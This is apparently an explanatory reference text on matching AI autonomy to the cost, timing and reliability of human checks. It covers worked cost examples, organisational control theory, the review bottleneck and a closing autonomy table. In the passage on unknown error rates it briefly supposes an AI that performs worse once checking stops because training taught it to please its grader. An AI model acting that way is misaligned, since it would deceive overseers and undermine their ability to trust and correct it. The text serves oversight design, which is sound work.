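Suppose an AI decides refund requests for a shop. It gets 2% of them wrong, each mistake costs $500, and an employee can review a decision for $5 but misses one mistake in ten. Without review, the expected loss is $10 per decision. With review, it is $5 + $1 = $6, so the shop should check. If the AI improves until only 1% of its decisions are wrong, the figures become $5 and $5.50, and the shop should stop checking every decision. The two options break even at an error rate of about 1.1%. (A check that rejects good work adds a further cost, which belongs in c.)

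How much autonomy to grant depends on whose losses count. Suppose $200 of each $500 loss falls on the shop and $300 on its customers. At the 2% error rate, a shop that counts only its own money has an expected cost of $4 without review and $5.40 with it, so it lets the AI work unchecked. Customers would be better off if the shop were liable for the full $500.

The formula also assumes that catching a mistake prevents the loss, which is false when the check comes after irreversible harm. Suppose an AI deletes old files for a company, and one deletion in 1,000 destroys something important, costing the company $1 million. Auditing each deletion afterward costs $100 and catches 99% of mistakes, while reviewing it beforehand costs $300 and catches 80%. If the company has backups, it recovers 95% of the loss from any mistake the audit finds.

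| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Remaining expected loss | Total per deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Audit afterwards, with backups | $100 | $60 | $160 |
| Audit afterwards, no backups | $100 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| Review beforehand, no backups | $300 | $200 | $500 |

Without backups, the excellent audit comes too late to prevent the deletion and is worse than no check in that case, though the company may learn something from it that helps with the next deletion. The mediocre review halves the expected loss because it happens in time. Making the harm reversible is cheapest, so a company that wants to give an AI more freedom may do better to buy backups than a better check.

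In practice, the company won't know the error rate. At the figures above, the advance review is worth its cost if at least about one deletion in 2,700 is a serious mistake. By the shortcut from the driving calculation, the company would need about 8,000 deletions without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is lower, so a month without one won't be enough.

Even with a long record, the AI's error rate may rise when the checking stops, especially if training taught it to satisfy whoever grades it. The company should therefore keep checking a random sample that the AI can't predict. Expected loss is also an average over many cases, and a company that loses its only customer database may not survive long enough for later gains to make up for it. The same is true of larger disasters. When people couldn't recover from a single failure, they should limit what the AI is able to do,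 however unlikely they think that failure is.

### Controlling results or controlling behaviour

Managers faced a version of this problem long before AI. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), the management scholar William Ouchi argued that the right way to control work depends on how well managers can measure its results and understand how it is done.

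In a tin can factory, managers know exactly how the machines should run, so they can check whether workers run them properly. The owner of a clothes shop may not be able to say what makes a good buyer, but she can count what sells. In a research laboratory, managers can neither measure the results reliably nor prescribe the steps. Ouchi thought such organisations rely on "clan control", which means choosing people carefully and giving them shared values and traditions.

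In *Control: Organizational and Economic Approaches* (1985), Kathleen Eisenhardt examined whether shops pay their sales staff a salary or a commission, and added the question of who bears the risk. Paying for results makes staff share the employer's aims, but it also lowers their pay when they have bad luck, such as a week of rain. Paying for behaviour makes more sense when results depend heavily on luck or the employer can easily see what staff are doing.

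Both ideas fit AI quite well. The pouring robot resembles the clothes shop's buyer, because its owner can't explain how it decides when to stop pouring but can read the scale. California treated Waymo more like the factory, because the state knows how a car should behave near a construction zone and deaths are too rare to guide its decisions. Process-based supervision applies the factory's approach to training.

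Ouchi's reasoning fits AI least well where he relied on shared values. A laboratory director can look at a scientist's career and knows roughly what motivates people. Developers try to train values into AI systems, but they often can't check whether the training worked. Eisenhardt's reasoning changes as well, because when a project fails, the loss falls on the AI's owner, its users or a stranger rather than on the AI. Controlling an AI by results therefore requires a person or company that pays when the results are bad.

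### When people can't check fast enough

Murray's *Seeing real value from AI* describes a recent economic model that reaches a similar conclusion about liability. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that AI has made work cheap to produce but not to judge, so the amount of human checking available limits how much people gain from AI. Catalini expects the profits to go to companies that can guarantee an AI's work and pay when it fails, which he calls "liability as a service".

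Suppose a small team's reviewers have ten hours a day in total and need 15 minutes for each code change, so they can review 40 changes a day. If their AI agents write 200 a day, the other 160 must wait or be merged without review. Because review is the bottleneck, doubling the agents' speed would only raise the number of unreviewed changes to 360 a day, while a tool that halved the review time would let the team review 80.

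The economists warn that if another AI does the reviewing, two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. They also worry about a shortage of human reviewers, because people learn to judge work by doing it and AI is taking over the junior jobs in which they learned. The paper cites research that found employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI had fallen by around 16%.

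This is a model, not a measurement of the whole economy, and it fits some kinds of work better than others. A program can quickly check even a very long formal proof, and some work, as in the refund example, isn't worth checking one piece at a time. The bottleneck is worst where mistakes are serious and only an expert can spot them.

An organisation that can't check everything could limit how much work it accepts. Suppose volunteers screen papers for a preprint server, and AI helps researchers write papers faster than the volunteers can read them. The server could limit each researcher to two submissions a month.

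A cap like this limits how many papers each person can submit for checking, but it doesn't improve the checking. A researcher with three excellent papers has to hold one back, even if others submit two weak ones each. The total number of papers can also keep rising if more people submit them.

### Matching autonomy to the check

A clear physical result justifies letting an AI work alone when people can check it easily, soon enough to prevent or repair harm, and often enough to notice rare failures. The result must also show any harm to the people the task could hurt. The table below is this reference's own synthesis, and readers should adjust it to the stakes of the task. If a task fits more than one row, the lower row takes priority.

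| What people can check | Example | Reasonable autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Every result, cheaply and at once, and mistakes are easy to undo | Pouring water onto a scale | The AI works alone, an automatic check reads each result, and a person looks at a random sample |
| Most faults before anybody uses the work | Changing a program | The AI works alone on a separate copy, and a person or independent check approves the release |
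| The result, but only after a long delay | Setting prices or approving loans | The AI acts within limits on money and volume, which people raise as results arrive |
| Common failures, but not the rarest and worst | Driving a taxi | The AI acts alone only in conditions where it has a good record, and regulators watch its behaviour and near misses and can narrow those conditions |
| The result, but not harm to outsiders | Running a factory that may pollute a river | The AI acts alone only after somebody independent starts measuring that harm |
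| Opinions about the work, but no dependable result | Choosing between research proposals | The AI advises and people decide |
| The result, but only after permanent harm | Deleting the only copy of a record | The AI proposes each action and a person approves it first |
| Nothing direct, because the test itself could be a catastrophe | Deciding whether a far more capable AI is safe to release | The AI helps with parts that people can check safely, and has no power to make or carry out the decision |
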